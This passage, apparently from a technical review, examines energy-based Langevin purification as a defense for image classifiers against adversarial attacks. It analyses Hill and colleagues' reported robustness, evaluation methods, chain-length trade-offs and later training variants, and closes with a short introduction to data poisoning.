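Real image energies have narrow and broad directions, and the attack may lie in either. Hill and colleagues found that attacked images tended to have only marginally higher energies than natural ones. In the toy model, a full-size attack raises the energy by about 600 if every direction has width 0.05, but only by about 17 if the width is 0.3. The energies of typical samples would vary by about 39, so attacks would stand out clearly only at the narrower width. The small measured difference suggests that attacks lie mostly in fairly broad directions, which take hundreds or thousands of steps to fade. The real energy is not quadratic, so this is only a rough guide.

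### How long the class lasts

Within a single well, features that identify the class fade just as an attack in the same direction does. A barrier between wells can preserve these features much longer because the average time to cross it grows exponentially with its height, as in the two-well example.

Whether a chain keeps its class is very sensitive to barrier height. Suppose 10% of chains leave their well within 1,500 steps, which corresponds to an average wait of about 14,000 steps. Raising the barrier by 2.3 makes the average wait ten times longer, so only 1% of chains leave within 1,500 steps. Lowering it by 2.3 increases the share to 65%. Training does not set these heights directly, so experiments are needed to show whether a model has a useful range of chain lengths.

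A longer chain erases more of the attack but is also more likely to lose the class. Going from 1,500 to 3,000 steps would reduce the remaining displacement in the broad well from 43% to 19% and raise the share of escaped chains from 10% to 19%.

The defense runs 150 chains from each image and averages the classifier's logits, so no single chain has to keep the class. In the two-well example with a barrier of 5, a chain of 26,000 steps ends in its original well only 57% of the time, but a majority vote among 150 such chains gives the right well about 95% of the time. This works because the two wells are equally deep. If one well held most of the probability, chains from both would eventually gather there and the vote would favour it whatever the input. One drawback of averaging is that it cancels some of the noise that would otherwise hide what remains of the attack.

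### Accuracy at different chain lengths

Hill and colleagues varied the chain length and measured accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, both unmodified and attacked using BPDA with EOT. To save time, they averaged over 7 chains at each attack step instead of the 15 in their main evaluation, so the accuracies under attack are slightly too high.

Chains of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness. With longer chains, robust accuracy rose gradually and levelled off at around 2,000 steps. Hill and colleagues chose 1,500 steps as a compromise between robustness, natural accuracy and computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of steps.

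Natural accuracy on the full test set fell from 95.3% without purification to 84.1% at 1,500 steps. Ten steps left natural accuracy at 95.9% but gave no useful defense, with accuracy at 0.01% even against PGD on the classifier alone.

That weaker attack shows most clearly how much the chain erases, because the attacker doesn't try to find changes that survive sampling. At 1,500 steps, accuracy under this attack was 78.9%, only 5 points below natural accuracy. The chain had removed most of the attack's effect, and the loss of class information lowered accuracy more than twice as much as what was left of the attack. Under the full adaptive attack, accuracy was 54.9%, 29 points below natural accuracy. An attacker who sees the purified images can evidently find changes that fade more slowly or that do more damage with the little that remains.

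Robust accuracy levels off near 2,000 steps, as expected if sampling removes the attack while slowly erasing the class. Robust accuracy can't exceed natural accuracy at the same chain length, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. As natural accuracy falls, each additional step raises robust accuracy less by removing the attack and lowers it more by erasing the class. With very long chains, robust accuracy should fall as well.

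Hill and colleagues used test images to choose the chain length, which may slightly inflate the reported robust accuracy. The effect is probably small, since they chose a length short of the plateau rather than the best point on the curve. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the sweep can't distinguish neighbouring lengths precisely.

### The same sweep with a non-convergent model

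Hill and colleagues repeated the sweep with their Adam-only model. Its long chains became oversaturated, so natural accuracy was poor, and robust accuracy was therefore poor too.

Running more chains and averaging them does not help if the model's energy wells around realistic images are much shallower than its other wells. All the chains escape into the deeper wells, where the classifier can't recognize the images.

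The comparison is good evidence that a defense needs chains that stay realistic for as long as it runs them, but it does not show that they must stay realistic indefinitely. In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues note that the original defense needed fewer than 2,000 steps, and they train models for that range. Defense does not always require 1,000 steps, either. In the same paper, they used 200 steps on ImageNet against attacks of up to 2/255.

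Oversaturation doesn't fully explain why JEM made a poor defense, though. After 1,500 steps, its accuracy under PGD on the classifier alone was 52 points below its natural accuracy of 75.5%, while the gap for Hill and colleagues' convergent model was 5 points. JEM kept the class of most natural images, and its main failure was not removing the attack. This fits the tendency of JEM's energy to reinforce an attack.

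### The Lyapunov exponent

Hill and colleagues also offer an explanation from chaos theory. Imagine two copies of a chain that start extremely close together and receive identical noise at every step. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the long-run rate at which the distance $|\delta|$ between them grows:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{|\delta(t)|}{|\delta(0)|}.$$

A positive exponent means that tiny differences grow exponentially, which is the usual definition of chaos. Hill and colleagues multiplied the noise in their sampler by a factor $\eta$, left the gradient unchanged, and measured the exponent $\lambda$ for a range of values of $\eta$. The exponent was zero when the noise was weak and became positive at a value of $\eta$ just below 1. They used $\eta = 1$ in training and purification, so the chains that defend images are slightly on the chaotic side of the transition.

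The reported exponent goes from zero to positive, so it doesn't strictly change sign. Hill and colleagues argue that it can't be negative because the dynamics neither expand nor contract along the direction of the gradient flow. The quadratic well is a counterexample. The distance between two copies with the same noise shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ at every step, however strong the noise, so the exponent is about $-0.02$ per step for a width of 0.05 and about $-0.0006$ for a width of 0.3. The broadest direction determines the maximal exponent, and a value like $-0.0006$ would be hard to tell from zero, so the measured zero may be slightly negative.

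A step pushes nearby images apart only where the energy curves downwards in some direction, such as on the ridges between wells, so the chain must visit such places regularly for the exponent to be positive. With weak noise, it seems to spend too little time there. The transition lies close to the narrow range of noise levels at which the model's long-run images look realistic. Hill and colleagues interpret this as a balance between the gradient, which forms patterns, and the noise, which breaks them up.

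The exponent is weaker evidence that sampling erases attacks. The quadratic well erases them completely without chaos, and chaos by itself enlarges the difference between the attacked and the original image. Chaos can still protect the classifier, because the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance and so can't predict where a small change will lead. This also makes attack gradients less informative. But the exponent describes infinitely small differences over an infinitely long run, whereas the attack changes the image by 8/255 and the defense runs for 1,500 steps.

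### Do the wells match the classes?

Keeping an image in its well helps only if the images in that well mostly belong to one class. The main evidence that they do is natural accuracy after 1,500 steps, which Hill and colleagues report as 84.1% on CIFAR-10 and 92.2% on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits. They trained the EBM without labels and the classifier without purified images, so neither network could adapt to the other.

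These accuracies show that the chains preserve the class, but not that barriers are the reason, because a chain can also preserve the class by moving slowly. In the toy well of width 0.3, which has no barrier, 43% of a displacement remains after 1,500 steps. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their samples still depend somewhat on the starting image at any chain length they can feasibly run.

Longer runs could distinguish between the two explanations. After 10,000 steps, a displacement in the toy well would shrink to less than half a percent of its original size, whereas a high barrier could hold a chain in place for far longer. Classifying the images at that point would show how many still have their original class. Another test is to run many chains from one photograph and see whether the results form a cluster clearly separate from those of other classes.

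Results on CIFAR-100 suggest that the match is only partial. The images have the same format as those in CIFAR-10 but fall into 100 classes instead of ten. With the same defense settings, natural accuracy was only 51.7%. The chains still preserve a lot, since guessing would give 1%, but the loss was probably large. Hill and colleagues don't give this classifier's accuracy without purification, but they quote 59.6% for an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training normally lowers natural accuracy, so the unprotected classifier was very likely better than that. If so, purification lowered accuracy by at least 8 points, and possibly by many more than the 11 points lost on CIFAR-10.

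The most likely reason is that the wells are coarser than the classes. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for maples, oaks and willows. An EBM trained without labels can learn a barrier between trees and buses, because few photographs show anything in between, but it is much less likely to learn one between oaks and maples. A chain could then turn one tree into another without leaving its well. The chains may instead stay close to the right class but blur the small details that distinguish it from similar ones. Hill and colleagues lean towards this view when they suggest that keeping the appearance of images more stable would help wherever classification depends on precise details.

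CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups of five related classes, which helps to check why purification changes an image's class. If purification mostly moves images between classes within a group, the energy wells follow the groups and are too coarse to separate individual classes. If the new errors are spread across unrelated classes, the barriers between wells are too low.

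## The Stochastic Security defense and its reported robustness, 2020-2021

Langevin sampling is random, so two runs from the same image can produce different pictures and different labels. Measuring the defense's robustness therefore requires a rule for which label counts as its answer. Hill and colleagues chose the label that the classifier favours on average over all possible runs, and they directed their attack at that average.

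### The averaged classifier

Let $T(x)$ be the random image that results from 1,500 Langevin steps starting at $x$, and let $f$ give the logits of a naturally trained classifier. The defended classifier is

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T(x)}\big[f(T(x))\big],$$

and its label is the class with the largest value in $F(x)$. Although $T(x)$ is random, $F(x)$ is not, because an expectation is a fixed number for each class. Nobody can compute it exactly, but an average over $H$ chains comes as close as one likes if $H$ is large enough:

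$$\hat F_H(x) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} f(\hat x_h), \qquad \hat x_h \sim T(x).$$

In practice the defender makes $H$ copies of the image, runs a chain from each with its own noise, classifies the results and averages the logits. Hill and colleagues used 150 chains. They reported that 100 chains took 13 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so labelling one image would take about 20 seconds.

They note that one could average class probabilities instead of logits. This can change the label, because a single chain that goes badly wrong has more influence on averaged logits than on averaged probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct class's logit exceeds the other's by 2, 2 and $-5$ in three chains. The average lead is $-1/3$, which gives the wrong label. The correct class's probabilities are 88%, 88% and 0.7%, which average to 59% and give the right label.

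The classifier was a Wide ResNet, a standard image classifier much larger than the EBM. Neither network was trained on adversarial images.

### Why a single run is an unfair test

A randomized classifier sometimes mislabels an image by chance, and a test that stops at the first wrong label counts those errors as successful attacks.

Take an image on which the correct class leads its closest rival by 0.3 on average, in units of the standard deviation of that lead from one chain to the next. Averaging over $H$ chains divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{H}$. If the averaged lead follows a bell curve, it falls below zero with probability $\Phi(-0.3\sqrt{H})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column below assumes that an attacker changes nothing and simply asks for the label 50 times:

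| Chains averaged | Wrong in one check | Wrong at least once in 50 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | Almost certain |
| 10 | 17% | 99.99% |
| 30 | 5% | 92% |
| 150 | 0.01% | 0.6% |

With 10 chains, this image would count as broken almost every time, even if the attack changed nothing. According to Hill and colleagues, earlier evaluations of random defenses used either a single run or the same 10 to 30 runs that the attacker used for the gradient. In their experiments, they found many images whose label varied with about 10 chains but was consistently correct with about 150.

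Because the defense averages over multiple chains, its reported robustness applies to a system that spends 20 seconds on every image. A faster version with fewer chains would be less robust. With only one chain per image, chance errors would become misclassifications, and an attacker able to resubmit the same image could exploit them.

### The attack, step by step

The attack combines BPDA with EOT. It runs $H$ chains from the current adversarial image and uses the gradient

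$$\Delta(x,y) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_{\hat x_h}\, L\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H} f(\hat x_{h'}),\, y\Big).$$

The attack computes the loss $L$ on the averaged logits. As in any BPDA attack with the identity, it uses the gradient at the purified images in place of the gradient at the input.

Averaging the chains' logits before computing the loss suits an attack on this defense. With the usual classification loss, an image's gradient is large if the classifier already misclassifies it and close to zero if the classifier is confidently right. If the attack averaged the losses of separate chains instead, much of its gradient would come from chains that were already misclassified. Computing one loss from the average logits gives every chain's logits the same weight.

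For each test image, the evaluation by Hill and colleagues proceeds as follows:

1. Label the unmodified image with 150 chains. If the label is wrong, the image counts as not robust and the attack is unnecessary.
2. Choose a random starting point within 8/255 of the image.
3. Run 15 chains from the current point, and compute both the averaged label and the attack gradient from them.
4. If that label is wrong, run 150 chains from the same point. If they also give a wrong label, the attack has succeeded.
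5. Otherwise take a PGD step of 2/255 with this gradient and return to step 3.

The attack takes 50 such steps, and the loop runs a 51st time to check the result of the last step. On CIFAR-10, Hill and colleagues repeated the attack from five random starting points.

To save computing time, the attack uses 150 chains only to confirm a possible success found with 15. Using 150 throughout would be ideal, but it would take ten times the computation, and 15 chains give nearly as good a gradient.

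Requiring two wrong labels also filters out more chance errors. In the example with an average lead of 0.3, 15 chains give a wrong label 12% of the time, and both checks are wrong in about one round in 70,000 if their random draws are independent. Over five attacks of 51 rounds, the chance of a false success is about 0.4%. This requirement hardly protects images that the averaged classifier really gets wrong. If the correct class trails by 0.3, 15 chains give a wrong label 88% of the time, and the check is repeated every round.

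It works less well for images closer to the boundary. With an average lead of 0.2, the probability of at least one false success in the five attacks is about one in three. False successes make the defense look slightly weaker than it is, whereas a poor attack gradient makes it look stronger.

### What the evaluation cost

One attack on an image that survives all 51 rounds takes 765 chains of 1,500 Langevin steps each, or about 1.1 million steps. Hill and colleagues report that evaluating the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images once took about two and a half days on four RTX 2070 Super cards.

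This agrees well with the timing of 13 seconds per 100 chains. The initial labelling needs 1.5 million chains. If only the 5,490 images that the defense still classified correctly after the attack went through every round, the attack would need another 4.2 million chains, and the total would take 2.1 days on four cards. If all 8,412 images with a correct initial label went through every round, the total would take 3.0 days. The actual time is between these two figures because the attack stops early on the images it breaks.

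The calculation also shows that the two and a half days cover only one of the five starting points. All five would take about 12 days on the same cards, or less if later attacks skipped images that an earlier one had broken. Each step of this attack needs 15 chains of 1,500 updates, whereas a step of an attack on an ordinary classifier needs one pass through the network. This is why Hill and colleagues say they worked at the limit of widely available hardware.

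### Results within 8/255

On CIFAR-10, the defended classifier labelled 84.1% of unmodified images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 54.9% under the full attack, compared with 78.9% when PGD was run without accounting for the sampling. This difference suggests that the identity approximation gives the attacker useful information, even after 1,500 noisy steps. The defense also passes one of the tests for obfuscated gradients, because the attack is stronger when it accounts for the purifier.

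These are the comparisons that Hill and colleagues made at the time, with the figures then current for each method:

| Method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin purification | 84.1% | 54.9% | BPDA with EOT |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | PGD |
| Semi-supervised adversarial training | 89.7% | 62.5% | PGD |

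TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unmodified images against robustness. The semi-supervised variant also learns from additional unlabeled images. Purification is 9 points more robust than standard adversarial training but 3 points less accurate on unmodified images. TRADES is slightly better than purification on both measures, and the semi-supervised network is clearly better.

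The rows come from attacks of unequal strength. PGD uses the exact gradient of an adversarially trained network, while the attack on the purifier replaces the 1,500 sampling steps with the identity when computing gradients. The first figure could therefore be a much looser upper bound than the rest. Croce and Hein's stronger attacks had lowered the accuracy of standard adversarial training by only about three points, but nobody had yet tested the purifier against similar attacks.

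Stochastic Security reported much higher robust accuracy than other defenses that transform the image. PixelDefend had a robust accuracy of 9% and MALADE 0.5%. The most similar defense, ME-Net, masks part of the image and reconstructs it. Its accuracy was 94% on natural images but 15% under BPDA with EOT, and its classifier was trained on transformed images.

Hill and colleagues repeated the test on two other datasets without changing any setting of the attack or the defense:

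| Dataset | Method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Langevin purification | 92.2% | 67.6% |
| SVHN | Standard adversarial training | 89.6% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Langevin purification | 51.7% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial training | 59.6% | 25.5% |

The 17-point advantage on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, looks like the best result in the paper, but Hill and colleagues trained the competing network themselves, so the advantage depends partly on how well they trained it. For CIFAR-100, they took the adversarial training figures from another group's paper. The purifier's lead on that dataset is 0.6 points, about the size of the statistical error on 10,000 images, and its natural accuracy is 8 points lower. Based on the CIFAR-100 results, a user would choose adversarial training unless they couldn't retrain the classifier.

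The attack broke a larger share of the correctly labelled images as the classes became harder to tell apart, rising from 27% on SVHN to 35% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on CIFAR-100. These shares are one minus the ratio of robust to natural accuracy. With 100 classes, the correct class usually has a close rival, so the attacker doesn't need to move the purified image as far. Standard adversarial training showed a similar weakness on CIFAR-100, where PGD broke 57% of its correctly labelled images.

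### Other perturbation sizes and the ℓ2 norm

Hill and colleagues ran the remaining tests on a fixed set of 1,000 random test images from CIFAR-10. They tested $\ell_\infty$ limits up to about 0.12, or 31 colour levels, and $\ell_2$ limits up to 2. They attacked the purifier with 50 steps of BPDA+EOT, and the adversarially trained networks with PGD.

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the purifier was more robust than standard adversarial training over a range of medium-sized perturbation limits, but less robust than the semi-supervised network. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it was more robust than both, and it beat standard adversarial training by a wide margin for medium and large limits.

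The $\ell_2$ result supports the argument that a purifier never trained on attacks should not be specialised to one norm. It is weaker evidence that purification is a better $\ell_2$ defense in general. Hill and colleagues suggest that their method probably did better because the rival defenses were trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks would have been the natural comparison.

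The sampling noise has the same strength in every direction, which suggests that the choice of norm should matter little to the purifier. An attack's $\ell_2$ size is a better guide to how well the noise can mask it. An $\ell_2$ attack at the usual limit of 0.5 is only 1.3 times the standard deviation of the noise that 1,500 steps add along its direction, while a full $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 is 4.5 times that standard deviation. The usual $\ell_2$ test is therefore much milder for this defense than the $\ell_\infty$ test.

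A change within the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 1.74, so an attacker with an $\ell_2$ limit of 2 can use every image that the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can. The defense's true robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ limit of 2 therefore cannot be higher than at 8/255, even if its accuracy under a particular $\ell_2$ attack is.

### More attack steps and more chains

An attack of 50 steps might be too short, especially as BPDA needs more steps than an exact gradient to make up for its errors. Hill and colleagues therefore ran a 1,000-step attack on their 1,000 images, with 20 chains per step instead of 15. At the usual speed, this takes up to 30 days on a single GPU. Most of the images that the attack broke were broken within the first 50 steps, and a small number over the next few hundred.

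They suspect that some of the late breaks were chance errors in the 150-chain check, which is plausible for images near the boundary. With an average lead of 0.2, the probability of a false success is about 0.13% per round, but it rises to 74% over 1,000 rounds. With a lead of 0.3, the probability over 1,000 rounds is about 1%. The longer an attack on a random defense runs, the more chances it has to succeed by luck, so 150 chains are too few to judge a very long attack.

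The attack grew stronger with more chains per step, until it levelled off at 20 to 30. For example, if the useful part of the gradient for some colour value is 0.3 times as large as its random variation from chain to chain, averaging 15 chains gives the right sign 88% of the time, and averaging 30 gives it 95%. Since the attack takes many steps, it can average out most of the remaining errors. Hill and colleagues acknowledge a small gap between their 15-chain attack and the strongest version, but expect that using five starting points made up for part of it.

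On the defender's side, 150 chains came close to the highest accuracy the method can reach, and more would have raised it slightly.

These checks are good evidence that 54.9% is close to what the averaged classifier would score if this attack had unlimited computing time, but they cannot show whether a different attack would do better. More chains reduce the random error in the gradient, but the error from replacing 1,500 sampling steps with the identity is the same in every chain, so averaging does not remove it. More attack steps and new starting points let the attacker search further, but with the same flawed gradient directions.

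### What Hill and colleagues claimed

The paper's narrowest claim is that the reported accuracy against BPDA with EOT closely approximates that of the ideal averaged classifier, and the tests above support it well.

In their abstract, Hill and colleagues claim state-of-the-art defense for naturally trained classifiers and results competitive with adversarial training. They say that, to their knowledge, no earlier transformation could secure a naturally trained classifier, and that they tested theirs against the strongest known attacks on purification. In the body, they concede that it falls short of the best adversarial training. "Competitive" is fair if the 54.9% is accurate, since that result falls between standard adversarial training and TRADES.

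In their conclusion they go further and call protecting naturally trained classifiers after training "a long-standing open problem that this work resolves". The experiments don't justify that claim, because the whole result depends on tests against one kind of adaptive attack. They also tested only one type of classifier, which is thin evidence that a purifier can protect existing classifiers in general.

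The claim to be first is also narrower than the conclusion suggests, because it depends on a distinction from Denoised Smoothing, which appeared at about the same time. Denoised Smoothing puts a denoising network in front of a fixed classifier and offers a provable guarantee. Hill and colleagues point out that its denoiser learns from the classifier's loss, whereas their EBM uses no information from any classifier. This difference matters to someone who wants one purifier for many classifiers.

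### The attacks that the paper did not run

The most important omission is an attack that uses the end-to-end gradient. Hill and colleagues say that differentiating through a preprocessing defense can be computationally infeasible or even impossible in theory. For a Langevin chain it is possible in theory, because every step has a derivative. They mention that the chain can be read as a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, with noise added at every layer. The network has 1,500 layers, each containing the gradient of the EBM.

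The attacker can save a great deal of memory by storing only the image after each of the 1,500 steps, rather than every intermediate result of the EBM, and recomputing the rest when working backwards. One CIFAR-10 image takes about 12 kilobytes, so a chain needs about 18 megabytes, and 15 chains need less than 300. Each backward step involves second derivatives of the energy, so the attack might take three or four times as long as BPDA. It would be slow but feasible on a few hundred images. The resulting gradient may still not be useful, since it may vanish or explode on the way back.

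Hill and colleagues approximated the gradient of purification only with the identity, which ignores how the EBM reshapes an image. An attacker could also use approximations between the identity and the exact gradient, such as the derivative of a small network trained to predict the average purified image, or the gradient through a shorter Langevin chain.

"Stochastic Security" also does not test the defense with AutoAttack, although it cites Croce and Hein's paper for its results on JEM. Standard AutoAttack would have been a poor fit because its components rely on the same image getting the same logits every time. It would have had to be adapted to use many chains per prediction.

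The same computing time also hinders attacks that don't use gradients. Hill and colleagues evaluated only white-box attacks, so they did not test a random search over permitted changes, which would avoid having to differentiate the chain. With 15 chains per prediction, a search that needs 5,000 predictions would take about 2.7 hours per image on one of their cards, or nearly four months for 1,000 images. The search would still be practical for an attacker who needs to fool the classifier on only one image.

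## Training for a chosen chain length, and larger images, 2022-2026

Purification needs chains to stay realistic only for as long as they are run. In *EBM Life Cycle* (2022), Hill and colleagues therefore stopped aiming for a correct density in their defensive models and devised a way to train them for chains of about 1,000 to 3,000 steps. They called these chains mid-run, although the earlier paper had called them long-run.

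### Setting the lifetime of a chain

As before, training keeps a persistent image bank and runs $K = 100$ Langevin steps on a batch of its images at every weight update. The change comes when an image returns to the bank. With a small probability $p$, the algorithm discards it and starts a new chain from a fresh image. The fresh image comes from a generator, a separate network that turns random numbers into a realistic picture in a single pass and whose weights stay frozen throughout. To train for chains of $K_{\text{def}}$ steps, Hill and colleagues set

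$$p = \frac{K}{K_{\text{def}}}.$$

An image then gets $1/p$ visits on average before its replacement, which comes to $K/p = K_{\text{def}}$ steps. For 2,000 steps, $p$ is 0.05.

Lifetimes vary widely around this average. With $p = 0.05$, about half of the images in a batch have taken 1,500 steps or more, but only about six in a thousand have taken 10,000. The weight updates are therefore based on many examples of what goes wrong in the first few thousand steps and almost none of what goes wrong later. Lowering $p$ extends the range, and Hill and colleagues found it could produce stable chains of at least 50,000 steps.

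JEM had also replaced 5% of its images at each visit, but with uniform noise, which can destabilize training. Generated images avoid this problem because their energy is already close to that of the photographs. Hill and colleagues say photographs would also work as starting images, but they preferred a generator because it lets the two networks produce images from scratch after training. Such starting points suit a purifier, which only has to keep a good image good. Hill and colleagues suggest that earlier work neglected them because it aimed to generate images, which is trivial if every chain starts from a good one.

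Replacing images also lets a small bank represent a large dataset. The ImageNet bank held 10,000 images. The paper does not give the batch size, but with batches of 100, about five chains would restart at each update, and about 750,000 different generated images would pass through the bank in 150,000 updates.

### Slowing the weights down

The weights also have to change slowly while a chain runs, so Hill and colleagues divided Adam's learning rate by 10 after 50,000 updates, and again after 75,000, 100,000 and 125,000. In the last 25,000 updates, the weights changed about 10,000 times more slowly than at the start. By the end, most chains in the bank had run entirely within this stage, so they were close to ordinary chains under one fixed model.

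To test how much lowering the learning rate matters, they trained the same kind of model on CIFAR-10 without lowering it. Its images had lost their realism after 1,500 steps, even though the chains started from photographs. Controlling the length of the training chains is evidently not enough by itself. The comparison includes only sample images, not the robust accuracy of the model that failed.

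### A small gain on CIFAR-10

Hill and colleagues attacked the new CIFAR-10 model with 50 steps of BPDA with EOT, within 8/255:

| Defense | Test images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2020 | 10,000 | 84.1% | 54.9% | 35% |
| Mid-run training, 2022 | 5,000 | 79% | 56.7% | 28% |

The 1.8-point gain in robust accuracy is about twice its statistical error, while the 5-point loss in natural accuracy far exceeds that error. TRADES has almost the same robust accuracy as the new model and about 6 points higher natural accuracy.

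It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the training, because Hill and colleagues give the length of the purification chains as 1,500 steps in the main text and 2,000 in the appendix's list of settings. If 2,000 is right, the longer chains alone could explain both changes, since extra steps in this range also raised robust accuracy and lowered natural accuracy with the original model. They also give two values for the rejuvenation probability, 0.05 in the text and 0.025 in the CIFAR-10 settings. The lower value would give training chains of 4,000 steps on average.

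The attacks differed too. The new one averaged 48 chains per step instead of 15, which should improve its gradients. But the printed algorithm starts from one random point per image instead of the five used in the original evaluation, which favors the new defense. The results support the claim that a model needs only mid-run stability to match the original defense, but they are weak evidence that it does better.

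Both evaluations also replace the sampling chain with the identity when computing gradients. *Robust Evaluation Framework On Adversarial Purification* (Du, 2025), a dissertation by a co-author of *EBM Life Cycle*, presents the same training methods and attacks that use the full gradient through the chain. These attacks exposed limits of EBM purification.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet test used 224-by-224-pixel images, each with 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image. Hill and colleagues took the design of their energy network from the discriminator of BigGAN, a large image generator, and used a BigGAN generator to supply fresh images. The classifier was an EfficientNet-B7 trained on ordinary images. BigGAN normally learns from labelled images, so some label information may have reached this purifier indirectly.

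They ran 200 steps, which is short-run by their own definition. But the noise per step was twice as large as on CIFAR-10, and sampling time grows with the square of the noise, so the run was equivalent to 800 steps at the CIFAR-10 setting. It was still much shorter than the average training chain, which is 2,000 steps at $p = 0.05$.

Against attacks within 2/255, the defense had a natural accuracy of 68.4% and a robust accuracy of 41.8% on 10,000 images. Hill and colleagues call this comparable with adversarial training. Their table includes two variants of adversarial training that need less computation, Fast AT and Free AT, which each reach 43.4% robust accuracy, with natural accuracies of 60.9% and 64.4%. The best adversarially trained network in the table uses smooth activation functions and reaches 82.2% natural accuracy and 58.6% robust accuracy against attacks within 4/255.

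An appendix reports a stronger attack on 1,600 images. It took 200 steps instead of 50 and averaged 32 chains at each step instead of 16, so it ran eight times as many chains per image. Robust accuracy fell by 3.8 points to 38%. That drop is nearly three times the statistical error, although Hill and colleagues say that the accuracy "remains consistent". The standard attack was too weak to measure the defense properly, and at 38% the defense is more than 5 points less accurate than even the variants that need less compute.

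Large images are much harder for this kind of defense than the small perturbation limit suggests. An attack that changes every colour value by 2/255 has an $\ell_2$ norm of 3.0 on an image this size. The noise added in 200 steps has a standard deviation of 0.28 along the direction of the attack, so the attack is about 11 times as large. For the original defense on CIFAR-10, the ratio was only 4.5 with a limit of 8/255, and at that limit on ImageNet it would be 43. With more colour values, a coordinated change to all of them has a larger norm, but the noise along any one direction stays the same, so the energy gradient has to remove a larger share of the attack.

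Hill and colleagues also tried purification with a score-based model. They ran the Langevin chain from each image at the network's lowest noise setting and attacked the defense with BPDA and EOT on 125 CIFAR-10 images. Natural accuracy collapsed before the chains had run long enough to give any robustness. Yoon, Hwang and Lee had reported success with score-based purification in 2021, so the result may depend on how the chain is run. It does fit the premise of mid-run training, since a score-based model learns without sampling and its training gives no direct control over how long a chain stays realistic.

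### Two banks for very long chains

Rejuvenation is a problem for a model that should have the right density. Hill and colleagues argue that a chain needs at least 50,000 steps, and perhaps many more, before its image is a fair sample from the model. With a single bank, every update would include images that have had too few steps.

They therefore used two banks. New images from the generator enter a burn-in bank, where they take Langevin steps. After about 75,000 steps, an image replaces one in the update bank, and a new generated image takes its place in the burn-in bank. Only the update bank supplies samples for the weight updates. This doubles the sampling, because each weight update now runs a batch from each bank.

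Chains of a million steps still tended to become oversaturated, so Hill and colleagues added two fixed terms to the energy:

$$U(x) = U'(x;\theta) + U'(x;\theta_0) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x\|_2^2.$$

The last term discourages extreme colour values. The middle term is an EBM they had trained earlier, with its weights $\theta_0$ now fixed. This EBM is known to oversaturate images, so it quickly drives the burn-in images towards oversaturation, and the trainable part $U'(x;\theta)$ then learns to counteract this.

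They measured the FID of 5,000 images after very long chains that started from generated pictures:

| Dataset | Image size | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 49.2 | 51.7 |
| CelebA | 64 × 64 | 37.4 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 82.3 | 77.8 |

Another 900,000 steps changed the scores little, except on CelebA. The images are stable but not good. Some of the million-step samples are visibly distorted, and a different model in the same paper, built for short-run generation, had an FID of 22.1 on CIFAR-10 (with 50,000 images, which lowers the score somewhat). Hill and colleagues report no defense results for the two-bank models. Testing these models as defenses would show whether a better density makes a better purifier, since they and the mid-run models come from the same group and use similar networks.

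### More sampling in training

The five CIFAR-10 models of Crum and colleagues differ only in the number of Langevin steps per weight update, from 50 to 200, so they show how more sampling in training affects the defense. Most of the tests used PGD on the classifier alone, with 1,000 images and perturbation limits up to 11/255. More Langevin steps in training improved the defense in these tests and also under BPDA with EOT, which Crum and colleagues ran only at 8/255 because it requires so much computation.

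Accuracy on unmodified images also rose with the number of sampling steps per update in training, so at least part of the improvement came from preserving the class better, independently of any attack. Every model had the same 250,000 weight updates, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of longer visits to the bank from that of more sampling in total. A model with 50 steps per update and four times as many updates would have helped to separate these effects.

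They also measured calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. The expected calibration error sorts the images into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

If the classifier is 90% confident on average about the images in a bin but gets 70% of them right, that bin adds 0.2 times its share of the images to the error. The error on purified adversarial images fell gradually with more training steps.

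Crum and colleagues then fitted a line to the five models at each attack strength and extended it to the point where purified images would be classified as accurately as clean images without purification. The fits give the training steps per update that this would take:

| Attack limit (× 1/255) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted steps | 338 | 348 | 247 | 655 | 651 | 419 |

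These predictions deserve little weight. They all lie beyond the 200 steps of the largest model and rest on one training run per setting. They are also inconsistent with one another, since removing an attack of 5/255 should not take fewer steps than handling images with no attack. If the lines continued past the target, attacked images would become easier to classify than clean ones, so the trend must flatten somewhere, but five points are too few to tell where. Training with 450 steps would take an estimated 3.25 days on one Tesla V100S graphics card, so testing the predictions would have been feasible.

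### Purifying poisoned training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of a classifier's training images so that it learns to make a particular mistake. A triggered poison teaches the classifier to give a chosen label to any image that contains a certain faint pattern. A triggerless poison makes it mislabel particular images that the attacker leaves unaltered. The changes are usually within 8/255 and the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so a person checking the dataset would probably not notice them.

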